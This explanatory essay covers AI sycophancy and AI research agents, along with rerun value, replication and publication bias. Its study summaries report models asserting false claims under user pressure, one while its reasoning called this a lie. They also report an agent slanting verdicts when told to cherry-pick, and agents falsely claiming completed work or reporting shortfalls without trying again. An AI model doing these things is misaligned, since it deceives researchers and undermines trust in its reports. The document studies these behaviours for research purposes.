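Models find it harder to keep a justified objection in longer arguments. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play a stubborn user who argued for a false belief for up to 25 turns. The AI user had to make a new argument each turn and could never concede. The test counted a collapse only if the tested model asserted the false claim in its own voice and without conditions. One set of questions assumed a false fact, and the other assumed a stereotype.

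| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The rates for false facts include between 2 and 8 questions in 100 that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, though a human checker agreed with 88% of its verdicts in a sample of 100. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Few people would repeat a mistaken belief 24 times, but the five-turn figures are closer to an ordinary disagreement and are still bad.

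Tang and colleagues also read the written reasoning of the models that expose it, and found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but its reply agreed with the user and left the note out. So more knowledge would not have prevented many of these collapses. The causes probably lie in training, which a later section covers.

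### The same estimates with a different verdict

A research agent can also give in to pressure when it interprets its results. Some years ago, 73 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times under each of three prompts, and each time it designed the analysis, wrote the code and drew a conclusion without human help.

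| Prompt | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Told the agent it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Told the agent to select the results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Giving the agents a belief changed their methods, but the small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be chance. The instruction to select results had a very large effect on Claude Code's verdicts and almost none on its estimates. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a rise that could also be chance.

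Claude Code rarely declared support by loosening a standard it had announced; more often, it had not announced one. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the selective prompt, 8 of 20 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support. Ten conclusions quoted a rule set in advance under the neutral prompt, compared with two under the selective prompt.

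The experiment used one dataset and one hypothesis, and the agent was following an explicit request to cherry-pick, so the result doesn't show how often agents give way to a disappointed researcher. It does show that the wording of a conclusion is a place to look for bias. Suppose the assistant tests the penalty on six sets of questions and accuracy rises on one of them. "The penalty helps on some tasks" and "no gain" could both describe that result, and someone who rechecked only the numbers would find nothing wrong with either. If the assistant and the researcher agree before the run that only a rise of at least half a point on the main test counts as a gain, they both have much less room to slant the conclusion.

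### How true evidence can mislead a careful person

The selective prompt at least made the selection explicit. A person can also receive selected evidence without asking for the selection or knowing about it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes how this affects someone who reasons perfectly.

In a hypothetical puzzle, a hidden rule produces sets of three numbers. A person sees 2, 4, 6 and thinks the rule is equally likely to be "numbers that go up in twos" or "any three even numbers". The second rule is correct, and one in ten of the sets it produces goes up in twos. A chatbot that draws its next example from the true rule will, nine times in ten, show a set like 4, 18, 6, which rules out "up in twos".

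A sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example from whatever rule the person has guessed. Someone who guesses "up in twos" gets 8, 10, 12. If they assume the example came from the true rule, they will judge it ten times as probable under "up in twos" as under "any even numbers", and Bayes' rule will raise their confidence in "up in twos" from 50% to 91%. Another such example will raise it to 99%. Both examples obey the true rule, and the person's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot drew them from it.

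Now suppose 1,000 people play, and half guess each rule. The 500 who guess "up in twos" rise to 91%. Of the 500 who guess "any even numbers", 450 see an example that rules out "up in twos", and 50 happen to see one that fits it and also move to 91%. The average confidence in "up in twos" is 550 × 91% / 1,000, or 50%, exactly where it started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this always happens if people pick their guesses in proportion to their beliefs:

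average new belief in h = Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

Here h is a rule, d is an example, and the sum runs over all possible examples. The p(d) outside the brackets is how often the chatbot shows the example, averaged over everyone's guesses. The p(d) inside is how often a person expects to see it. For a sycophantic chatbot the two are equal and cancel, so the group's belief stays the same even though individuals become more certain.

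Batista and Griffiths then ran a version of the puzzle with 557 people and GPT-5.1. The true rule was again any three even numbers. In each of three rounds, participants saw an example, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
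| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no instructions about which examples to choose, GPT-5.1 had about the same effect as an AI told to confirm every guess. The difference between contradicting and confirming examples could be chance for finding the rule, but not for confidence. More people dropped out before the last rating in the random group (16.1%) than in the confirming group (1.8%), so the random group's fall in confidence is less certain than it looks. But the fivefold difference in rule discovery between random examples and GPT-5.1 without instructions is hard to explain away.

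The puzzle took five minutes, had nothing at stake, and was not a research task. However, a literature search can select evidence in the same way. If the researcher asks for papers in which a consistency penalty helped, the assistant may find five real ones, and she will become more confident without good reason. A search for every test of such a penalty would serve her better. It would also better serve an assistant inclined to object, since random examples worked better than those chosen to contradict.

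### Models that ignore good corrections

A developer could reduce sycophancy by training a model to change its mind less, but the model might then also resist good reasons to change it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several existing remedies for sycophancy, some applied in training and others only when the model answers. They distinguished answers that a model changed merely because a user objected from those it changed for a good reason. Remedies that reduced unjustified changes often reduced justified ones too, even when the training also aimed to preserve justified changes.

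The distinction between threshold and discrimination, used earlier to separate strict assistants from good judges of a proposal, also applies here. Suppose an assistant withdraws its objection in 90% of the cases where the researcher brings real evidence and in 60% of the cases where she only insists. Raising the threshold without improving discrimination could cut withdrawals under mere insistence from 60% to 20%. By the same bell-curve arithmetic, withdrawals in response to real evidence would fall from 90% to about 57%. The assistant would look far less sycophantic in a test like UNESCO's, but it would dismiss more than four in ten valid corrections.

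*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models less likely to adopt a position endorsed by a user were also less likely to adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. The correlation between the two rates was 0.90 among models with downloadable weights. On half of the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source gave the right answer. The two rates still moved together when the comparison included prompts that warned models only about agreeing with users.

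The pattern also holds when the pressure comes from other AI agents. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested models against a unanimous group of peers that either contradicted a model that was right or corrected one that was wrong. Remedies that helped models resist mistaken peers also made them ignore correct ones. In a group of research agents, a setting that keeps the others from accepting one agent's buggy result may therefore also keep them from believing an agent that finds the bug.

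A model that firmly resists wrong suggestions isn't necessarily the best at judging which corrections to accept. *Wavering Oracles* (2026), a study aimed at scientific use, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash initially answered 95.3% of questions correctly and resisted a wrong suggestion 95.3% of the time. GPT-4o initially answered only 83.3% correctly, but had the highest score for selective updating, which measures how well a model accepts good corrections and rejects bad ones. Both models are now old, but the study's proposal to report resistance and selective updating separately is still sensible.

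This trade-off does not always hold. *SWAY* (2026) found that making Claude Sonnet reason step by step almost eliminated its tendency to agree with whatever a question's wording presupposed, while its answers still shifted in the right direction when the prompt contained evidence. However, these were debate questions, such as whether the United States should continue fracking, so the model had no correct answer to abandon. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), the balance between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depended on how much the model could write before answering. When it had room to reason, even a challenge that contained no information could prompt it to reconsider usefully. An assistant may therefore respond worse to an objection if it is limited to one line than if it can write a page.

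The evidence so far concerns general questions. In research, the assistant first has to recognise that a correction is an improvement. *SciΠvot* (2026) gave models two versions of a research plan, along with the project's files, and asked them to pick the version that reflected a person's correction. GPT-6 Astra was right in about 60% to 64% of 248 cases, depending on the settings; guessing would have scored 50%. People's corrections aren't always improvements, so some of those misses may have been reasonable. But if a researcher explains why her colleague's run was a bad test, this result gives her little assurance that the assistant will recognise she is right.

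How an assistant responds to pressure also depends on whether its memory includes the source of what it believes. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models whose memory kept an old, wrong value but not its source. When a user supplied the correct value, Claude Opus adopted it in only 22% of trials. In the rest it declined to give any value. Some caution was reasonable, because Opus had nothing in memory to check the user's value against, and it accepted wrong values in just 3% of trials. With the source restored, Opus and Claude Sonnet rejected false values every time, and the strongest models resisted four turns of pressure and a fabricated source in at least 90% of trials. The task was narrow, but an assistant whose only record of a failure is a note such as "no gain" is in much the same position. With the colleague's code and saved model, it could check the researcher's explanation instead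 of choosing whom to believe.

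## When is it worth running the experiment again?

The researcher and the assistant could run the experiment again instead of arguing about why the colleague's run failed. But a rerun takes money and machine time, and some disputes aren't worth that much. Decision theorists judge whether a test is worth running by the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning a result before deciding, minus the cost of learning it.

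### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a working penalty would be worth $50,000 to the team. A full run, meaning enough full-size training runs to settle the question, costs $5,000. A pilot, which trains the same model for a much shorter time, costs $300. The pilot comes out positive for 80% of the ideas that work and 10% of those that don't.

The team can drop the idea and earn nothing, pay for the full run at once, or start with the pilot and pay for the full run only if the pilot is positive. If p is the chance that the idea works, the expected profits are:

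full run at once = p × $50,000 − $5,000

pilot first = 0.8p × $50,000 − [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)] × $5,000 − $300

If an idea had a 30% chance of being right and then failed one test with 50% power, its remaining chance, p, is 18%. Doing the full run without a pilot earns $4,000 on average. If the team runs a pilot first, it gets a correct positive 14.4% of the time and a false positive 8.2% of the time. On average, it then gains $7,200, spends $1,130 on full runs and $300 on the pilot, and keeps $5,770.

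The pilot's value of information is the difference, $1,770. It comes from the 77% of cases in which the pilot is negative. In those cases, the chance that the idea works drops to about 5%. A full run pays only if that chance is above 10%, so the team cancels it. Cancelling saves $3,870 on average but loses $1,800 on average by dropping ideas that would have worked.

If the old test had 95% power instead, p is 2.2%. Running the full experiment right away then loses $3,900 on average, and the pilot roughly breaks even.

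| Power of the old test | Chance the idea works | Full run at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the colleague's run) | 29% | $9,500 | $9,785 |
| 50% | 18% | $4,000 | $5,770 |
| 95% | 2.2% | −$3,900 | about $0 |

The prices are the same in every row, so what the team should do depends only on the strength of the old evidence. At these prices, starting with the pilot is best whenever the chance of success is between about 2.2% and 31%. An assistant that puts the chance at 5% and a researcher who puts it at 25% should both choose the pilot, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. In the running example, the researcher's notes on her 200 questions raised the combined estimate to 55%, so the team should skip the pilot and go straight to the full run.

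The result depends on the pilot being a fair test of the proposal. Suppose the team saves time by running the pilot on a small model. As before, a penalty that helps the large model has a 40% chance of also helping the small one. The pilot then comes out positive for only 38% of the penalties that work (40% of 80% plus 60% of 10%). At p = 18%, starting with the pilot is now worth about $2,370, less than the $4,000 from running the full experiment right away. The pilot still costs only $300, but it would lead the team to drop most of the penalties that work. If the old failure was also on a small model, the pilot is worth even less, because both tests can miss a penalty that works only on large models.

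The cost of a rerun should also include the value of whatever else the machines could have done. *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences* separates the direct costs of a replication from its opportunity costs, the research that people could have done instead. Suppose the next idea in the queue would earn $4,500 in the same slot. At p = 18%, going straight to the full run then loses $500. Starting with the pilot is still worth about $4,750, because the team needs the slot less than a quarter of the time.

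### How replication researchers choose what to repeat

Replication researchers have a similar problem, because they can't repeat every published study. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, define a claim's replication value as

replication value = value of knowing whether the claim is true × uncertainty about it

They call this "essentially identical" to the expected value of perfect information, the most that anyone should pay to learn the truth for certain. On this definition, another 20 replications of the Stroop effect would have almost no value. (People are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word names a different colour, and psychology classes demonstrate this every year.)

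People who run replications seem to think in much the same way. In 68 of the 85 replication reports that Isager and colleagues discuss, the team explained why it had chosen that study. Importance came up in 52 of those reports, uncertainty in 51, the team's own research interests in 16, and low cost or feasibility in only four.

One measure of uncertainty that Isager and colleagues suggest is 1 − 2 × |0.5 − p|, which is highest when the claim is as likely to be true as false. In the penalty example, however, perfect information is worth most when p is 10%, where a full run only just breaks even. Knowing the truth in advance would be worth $4,500 there, but only $2,500 at p = 50%. The two mistakes have very unequal costs, since a useless full run wastes $5,000 and a missed success forfeits $45,000. At even odds the team should clearly go ahead, so an answer is less likely to save it from a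 mistake. Isager and colleagues note that a fuller model could value learning that a claim is true differently from learning that it is false, and the team would need such a model.

Replication value only ranks claims against each other, so it can't show whether any of them is worth a rerun. Using it also means assuming that the rerun will reduce the uncertainty. Isager and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when people doubt a claim because of a bad design and the replication copies that design. Running the colleague's code again without checking it for bugs could be the same mistake.

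A later paper turned the idea into a formula that anyone can calculate from public records. Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, estimate value from a paper's yearly citations and uncertainty from its sample size, n:

replication value ≈ citations per year × 1/√n

A study with 100 participants and 10 citations a year scores 1, and the same study with 400 participants scores 0.5. The formula would score the colleague's log entry zero, because nobody can cite it. Isager and colleagues don't recommend using the formula until somebody has validated it. They also avoid p-values, which can't show that an effect is absent, and an assistant ranking old failures should avoid them too.

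Other researchers have criticised the formula based on citations and sample size. In *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, Bekkers would replace those two measures with transparency, test severity, societal impact and the information a replication would provide. *Use and Misuse of a Fast Approximation* argues that the formula should not replace judgment, because studies with few citations or large samples can still be worth repeating. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* surveyed people who had run replications and found five kinds of reasons for choosing a study: interest, doubt, impact, methodology and feasibility.

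The researcher and the assistant are deciding about one idea and can estimate the resources a rerun would need, so they should calculate its expected net benefit directly. A quick score would be more useful to an assistant with thousands of logged failures and time to review only ten. The score could be the likely gain from each idea multiplied by the chance that the old test missed it.

If the team instead wants to know how often its logged failures are wrong, it should rerun a random sample of them. Choosing the most valuable candidates would bias the estimate, as Isager and colleagues point out.

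### A rerun that both sides will accept

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting opposite results on whether people work harder toward goals they helped to set. They designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988. Researchers now call such a project an adversarial collaboration. The main cause of the disagreement was that Erez's instructions only told participants what their goal was, while Latham's also gave reasons for it.

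The researcher and the assistant can do the same on a small scale by agreeing beforehand which results would change their minds. She could agree to give up the penalty if the 90% confidence interval for its gain lies wholly below half a point, the smallest gain she cares about. The assistant could agree to drop its claim that the penalty does nothing if the interval lies wholly above zero. An interval from 0.1 to 0.4 would meet both conditions, meaning the penalty works but isn't worth keeping. An interval from −0.2 to 0.7 would meet neither, so they should also decide in advance whether to do more runs in that case.

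This agreement also determines how large the experiment must be. If the random seed typically shifts a score by half a point, the team needs about 13 runs with the penalty and 13 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a real half-point gain, even if the test questions add no noise. Detecting a full-point gain takes about a quarter as many runs.

The rerun should include a positive control, which is a change already known to have an effect about as large as the one the team is looking for. Suppose the team knows that removing one step from its training recipe lowers the score by half a point. If the experiment can't detect that drop, it couldn't have detected a half-point gain from the penalty, and a null result is only weak evidence against the penalty. A positive control wouldn't reveal a bug in the penalty's own code, so the team still needs to check that disagreement fell.

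The rerun should change only the disputed condition. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a setting at once has only observed a difference, not tested its hypothesis. If the researcher blames the old model's size, the rerun should keep the old weight of 0.1 and use a larger model. If she blames the weight as well, the team should test all four combinations of old and new size with old and new weight. She may only care that the model improves, but the next person to read the log will probably want to know which change mattered.

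The team also needs to decide when to stop. If it checks the results after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Stopping at the first disappointing batch makes the team more likely to miss a real gain.

A team that wants to check its results early can use e-values. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. The team multiplies the scores from successive tests and can stop as soon as the product reaches 20, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 5% if there is no effect. POPPER, an AI system that designs a series of tests to try to refute a hypothesis, combines its results this way.

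In a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Part of the gap may be because researchers use registered reports to test more doubtful ideas. A team can get much of the benefit of a registered report by writing its plan in the log before the run and recording the outcome whatever it is.

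*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes a related rule for AI agents that analyse existing data. Every claim should come with the agent's best attempt to refute it. Researchers used to be able to say that such attempts took too much time, but an agent can make them in very little time.

To show the danger, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both agents succeeded using defensible methods. The first found that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for every additional 10 units of vitamin D, a highly significant result. The second found essentially no change.

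The second agent's analysis doesn't rule out the effect that the first agent found. The first agent's estimate is −0.0045 per unit, which is inside the second agent's 95% interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. Someone who read only the two conclusions would think that one agent had refuted the other.

Fa and Culjak mainly worry about false positive claims, but their rule should apply to refutations too. Before an assistant reports that the penalty failed, it should try to show that its null result is a mistake, for example by looking for a bug or trying a different weight. Fa and Culjak also argue that more analysis of old data can't replace a new experiment. The need for a new experiment is often a serious obstacle in medicine, but less so in machine learning, where the assistant can usually run one.

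### Can the assistant trust its own null result?

The best evidence on how agents handle failed hypotheses comes from two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the corresponding agent's paper and rejected it.

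The agents proposed hypotheses that resembled the human researchers' own first ideas, and did nearly all the engineering without help. But they rejected those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent was trying to detect when a model's input is unlike its training data. It gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

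The agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, so their weak tests eliminated the most promising ones early. They rarely went back to these ideas, though both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But an honest agent can still record a false refutation if it runs a weak test and believes the result.

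Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them toward writing up a negative result. When the team repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model again ran experiments that were too small, though it found more realistic data.

Other evidence points to similar faults. In *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents received questions from published machine-learning papers and had to rediscover the findings with experiments of their own. The best agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, scored 46.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect claims. Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of missed findings into types, which include:

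- a design without an essential control
- faulty code, such as a program that fails to extract the model's answers
- too few samples
- stopping after writing the code, without running the experiment
- overlooking a pattern in data that the agent had collected correctly

Bad plans and bad conclusions caused more errors than bad code. In one task, the published study had found that GPT-3.5's predictions of medical costs and hospital stays depended on patients' race. One agent asked GPT-3.5 for 500 predictions but got only 182 that its program could read. The agent found no significant differences and concluded that the model didn't favour any group. An assistant that found this conclusion in a log might cite it as a refutation, even though the experiment had lost almost two thirds of its data.

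Wang and colleagues ran these agents mainly in August 2025, and later models are much stronger. A chemistry study from April 2026 found a related weakness, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* In 619 tasks, agents ignored evidence at least once 68% of the time and used contrary evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. The study didn't test agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so these figures may not apply to the best current systems.

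*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models. Scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and said what a good one must include. Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups. None of the 135 submissions met every requirement, and 114 failed the integrity check, which covered problems such as numbers that contradict the records. In 68 submissions, the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't.

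The newest models did much better on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and falsely claimed to have completed work in only one. Claude Opus 5.5 passed it on four. One failed item failed the whole check, and GPT-6 Astra satisfied about 98% of the individual items. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have graded its own work leniently.

Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58. In 34, an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a poor solution instead of trying again. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program to check that it had finished its experiments. The program reported that all 41 were complete, but it had taken its list from a schedule that left out four planned experiments. Comparing the program's output with the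 original plan would have caught the mistake, but rereading the output alone wouldn't have.

An assistant should therefore treat its own null result as weaker evidence than the experiment's nominal power suggests. Suppose an experiment would have 95% power if everything worked, but a quarter of such experiments contain a fault that hides any real effect. Its true power is then about 71%, and a null result lowers a 30% chance of a real effect to 11%, not 2.2%. At 11%, another pilot is worth about $3,400. If a positive control and other checks reduce the share of faulty experiments to 5%, the null result lowers the chance to about 4%, and another pilot is worth only about $740.

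### If experiments are cheap, why argue?

When the assistant can run a test for less than the cost of the researcher's time, she might reasonably tell it to stop objecting and try everything. She would be right about the smallest tests, because the assistant shouldn't write a page about whether a one-minute experiment will work.

Testing everything produces many false positives, though. Suppose a team runs the $300 pilot on 1,000 ideas that each have a 2.2% chance of working. About 18 of the 22 good ideas give a positive result, but so do about 98 of the 978 bad ones, so roughly 85% of the positives are false. The pilots and a full run on each positive would cost the team about $877,000, and the good ideas it found would be worth $880,000.

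Repeating the same test causes the same problem. If ten agents independently run this pilot on the same useless idea, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets a positive result. If the researcher sees only that result, she will think the idea passed its test. A stricter threshold would reduce false positives but miss more ideas that work, unless the tests were larger. *Autonomous Research Agents* observes that agents can now calculate significance automatically, but no automatic process checks whether a test was powerful enough or corrects for the number of tests.

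Somebody also has to check the results. If each positive result takes an hour, the 115 or so from the 1,000 pilots would take one person almost three weeks. Cheaper computing doesn't shorten that work, and it can easily add to it by producing more results.

A pilot that takes no time or compute is still useless if no result would change the team's decision. If the idea has a 1% chance of working, a positive pilot raises that to only 7.5%, which is below the 10% that would justify a full run, so the team would drop the idea whatever the pilot showed. The team can learn this before running anything by spending a few minutes arguing about the old evidence. They can also learn that the planned pilot would use the wrong model or the wrong weight.

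## How should the assistant report a negative result?

The researcher and the assistant can argue about the old run only because the colleague wrote it down. Many negative results leave no record. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem, because researchers publish the studies that find something and leave the rest in a drawer. The published studies on a question therefore look more favourable than all the studies done on it, which is called publication bias.

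### Why null results stay in the drawer

Publication bias is hard to measure because there is usually no list of unpublished studies. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits avoided this problem by tracing 221 survey experiments that a US programme had run for social scientists between 2002 and 2012. The programme had reviewed every proposal and required adequate samples, so poor study quality can't easily explain the null results.

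About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication, so most of the missing null results were lost before any journal was involved.

Twenty-six of the researchers who had dropped a null result explained why. Fifteen thought that no journal would want it, and nine had turned to other projects. The other two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easier to recruit. Readers of those two papers won't learn that a better test had found no effect.

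Suppose that 20 teams test a useless idea and one of them gets a positive result by chance. At the rates Franco and colleagues found, about four of the 19 null results would be published. If the positive result were published too, the idea would seem to have worked in one test in five instead of one in 20.

Researchers who expect null results to be received poorly may be right. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) asked 480 economists to judge invented studies that had either a large effect or almost none, with the same sample size and standard error (the typical size of the random error in an estimate). The economists thought the null versions were 14 percentage points less likely to be published and rated them lower in quality. Journal editors showed about the same bias as PhD students. Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, so the exact figures may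 not hold for the whole profession.

In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers also rated the null results as much less precise, although the standard errors were identical. They seem to have confused a small effect with a noisy measurement. In the main experiment, the economists marked down the quality of null results more when they saw a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance, than when they saw the standard error. An assistant should therefore report the size of the effect and its margin of error, not just "no significant effect".

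Reporting the margin of error can also keep a reader from making too much of a null result. In one of the invented studies, a grant raised students' graduation rate by 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9. The 95% interval runs from about −4.6 to 6.8 points. It includes the 6.6-point gain that other participants saw as the positive result, so the null result doesn't refute the positive one.

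An assistant doesn't need publications and can write a log entry in seconds, so it should log every negative result it produces, including those from small pilots.

### Failed findings stay in circulation

Even a published negative result may have little influence. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) looked at four well-known psychology findings that much larger replications had contradicted. The table gives effects in standard deviations, except for the smile study, where they are points on a rating scale.

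| Finding | Original effect (people) | Replication effect (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Using self-control leaves less of it for the next task | 2.05 (67) | 0.04 (2,141) |
| Posing a smile makes cartoons seem funnier | 0.82 (92) | 0.03 (2,124) |
| Reminders of money make people more accepting of the social system | 0.80 (30) | 0.01 (6,333) |
| Seeing the American flag makes people more conservative | 0.50 (70) | 0.01 (4,896) |

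After the replication, favourable citations of the smile study fell from 88% to 78% of the total, and unfavourable ones rose from 0% to 7%. For the self-control study, the favourable share fell only from 79% to 77%. Only 18% of the articles that cited the self-control study in 2019 also cited its replication. That replication used a newer computer task from a 2014 study, and more than 88% of the articles citing the 2014 study mentioned the replication. Readers of the little-known 2014 study were therefore far more likely to learn of the failure than readers of the famous self-control study.

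Scientists may have good reasons to keep believing a finding after a failed replication, and supporters of these four findings have challenged the replications. But of the 60 articles that cited the original study favourably and also cited the replication, only 31 gave any argument for the original. Across all the articles that cited both, Hardwicke and colleagues counted 58 arguments in defence of the originals. Forty-five were that differences in method or some other moderator explained the failed replication, 11 were based on other evidence, and two were doubts about the replicators' skill.

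Larger samples also show small changes in citations, which probably reflect a real effect of failed replications. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little evidence that 95 replications had changed how people cited the original studies. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original also cited its replication. These two analyses used largely the same replications, so they count as little more than one piece of evidence. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) covered 228 papers that had failed to replicate and found a clearer decline, averaging 14%.

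Journals retract papers that contain serious errors or fraud, so a retraction should be a much stronger warning. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, in which biomedical articles cited a paper after the year of its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Acknowledgment is more common for notorious papers. One earlier study they review found that 72% of the citations from 2011 to 2018 to Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction.

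Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers had about 1.3 times as many citations as the others before retraction, but only about half as many two years after it. People who still cite a retracted paper rarely warn their readers that it was retracted.

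An assistant that checks a finding by reading the papers that cite it will often miss that the finding has failed, so it should search separately for replications and retractions. When it records a negative result of its own, it should put the note where the next person will look, which for the loss term is next to the penalty's code as well as in a log of 10,000 runs.

A note reporting a negative result needs more than a label such as "failed". FORRT, a group that promotes open research, collected hundreds of doubtful findings in *Replications & Reversals*, with a status, sample sizes and effect sizes for many of them. One entry covers the claim that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly. Its status is "reversed", meaning that the effect went the other way, but neither of the two later effect sizes in the entry shows a reversal. A reader can spot this mismatch only because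 the entry includes the numbers. FORRT warns that volunteers supplied the data and that nobody has checked all of it.

### Scientists do change their minds when they see the evidence

We can't tell from citations whether people have rejected a negative result or never heard of it. In *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) tracked the beliefs of 1,096 psychologists directly. The psychologists read summaries of studies that large projects were about to replicate, and estimated the chance that each effect was real and not trivially small. A year or more later, they read the replication results and estimated again. McDiarmid compared their answers with those of a Bayesian model that started from each person's own beliefs and was based on the assumption that the replications were trustworthy.

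| What the replication implied | Before | After | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief should fall | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Belief should rise | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists' beliefs moved in the right direction both times, but only about 60% as far as the model's when they should have fallen and 40% as far when they should have risen. Doubts about the replications don't seem to explain the whole gap. Even among people who gave a replication the highest marks for quality and similarity to the original, belief fell only to 17%, compared with 4% in the model.

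Personal investment didn't explain the shortfall either. People with more invested in a finding lowered their belief more than others, partly because they had started out more confident. Among people who started with the same belief, those with more invested ended up only very slightly more confident. People also showed little sign of becoming more critical of a replication's methods when they disliked its result. Those who described themselves as more intellectually humble revised their beliefs slightly more.

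The model may predict too large a fall, since a careful reader can doubt that any replication tests exactly the original claim. Participants may also have guessed what the study was about and tried to look open-minded. Still, a fall from 63% to 28% is far larger than anything in the citation data. This suggests that showing people the evidence matters more than overcoming their resistance to it. The assistant does much of this by telling the researcher about the log entry.

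The assistant should calculate how much a negative result changes the chance of success. If a strong null result should lower that chance from 63% to 5%, the assistant should give both numbers, because a reader left to work it out will probably arrive at too high an estimate.

### Explaining why the idea failed

Education researchers have studied refutation texts, which correct a mistaken belief by stating it, saying that it is wrong, and explaining what is true instead. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) gives an example about the peregrine falcon. Many people think the bird is on the US list of endangered species, but this is false, because the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. One theory is that such texts work because the reader has the old belief and the new explanation in mind at the same time and can compare them.

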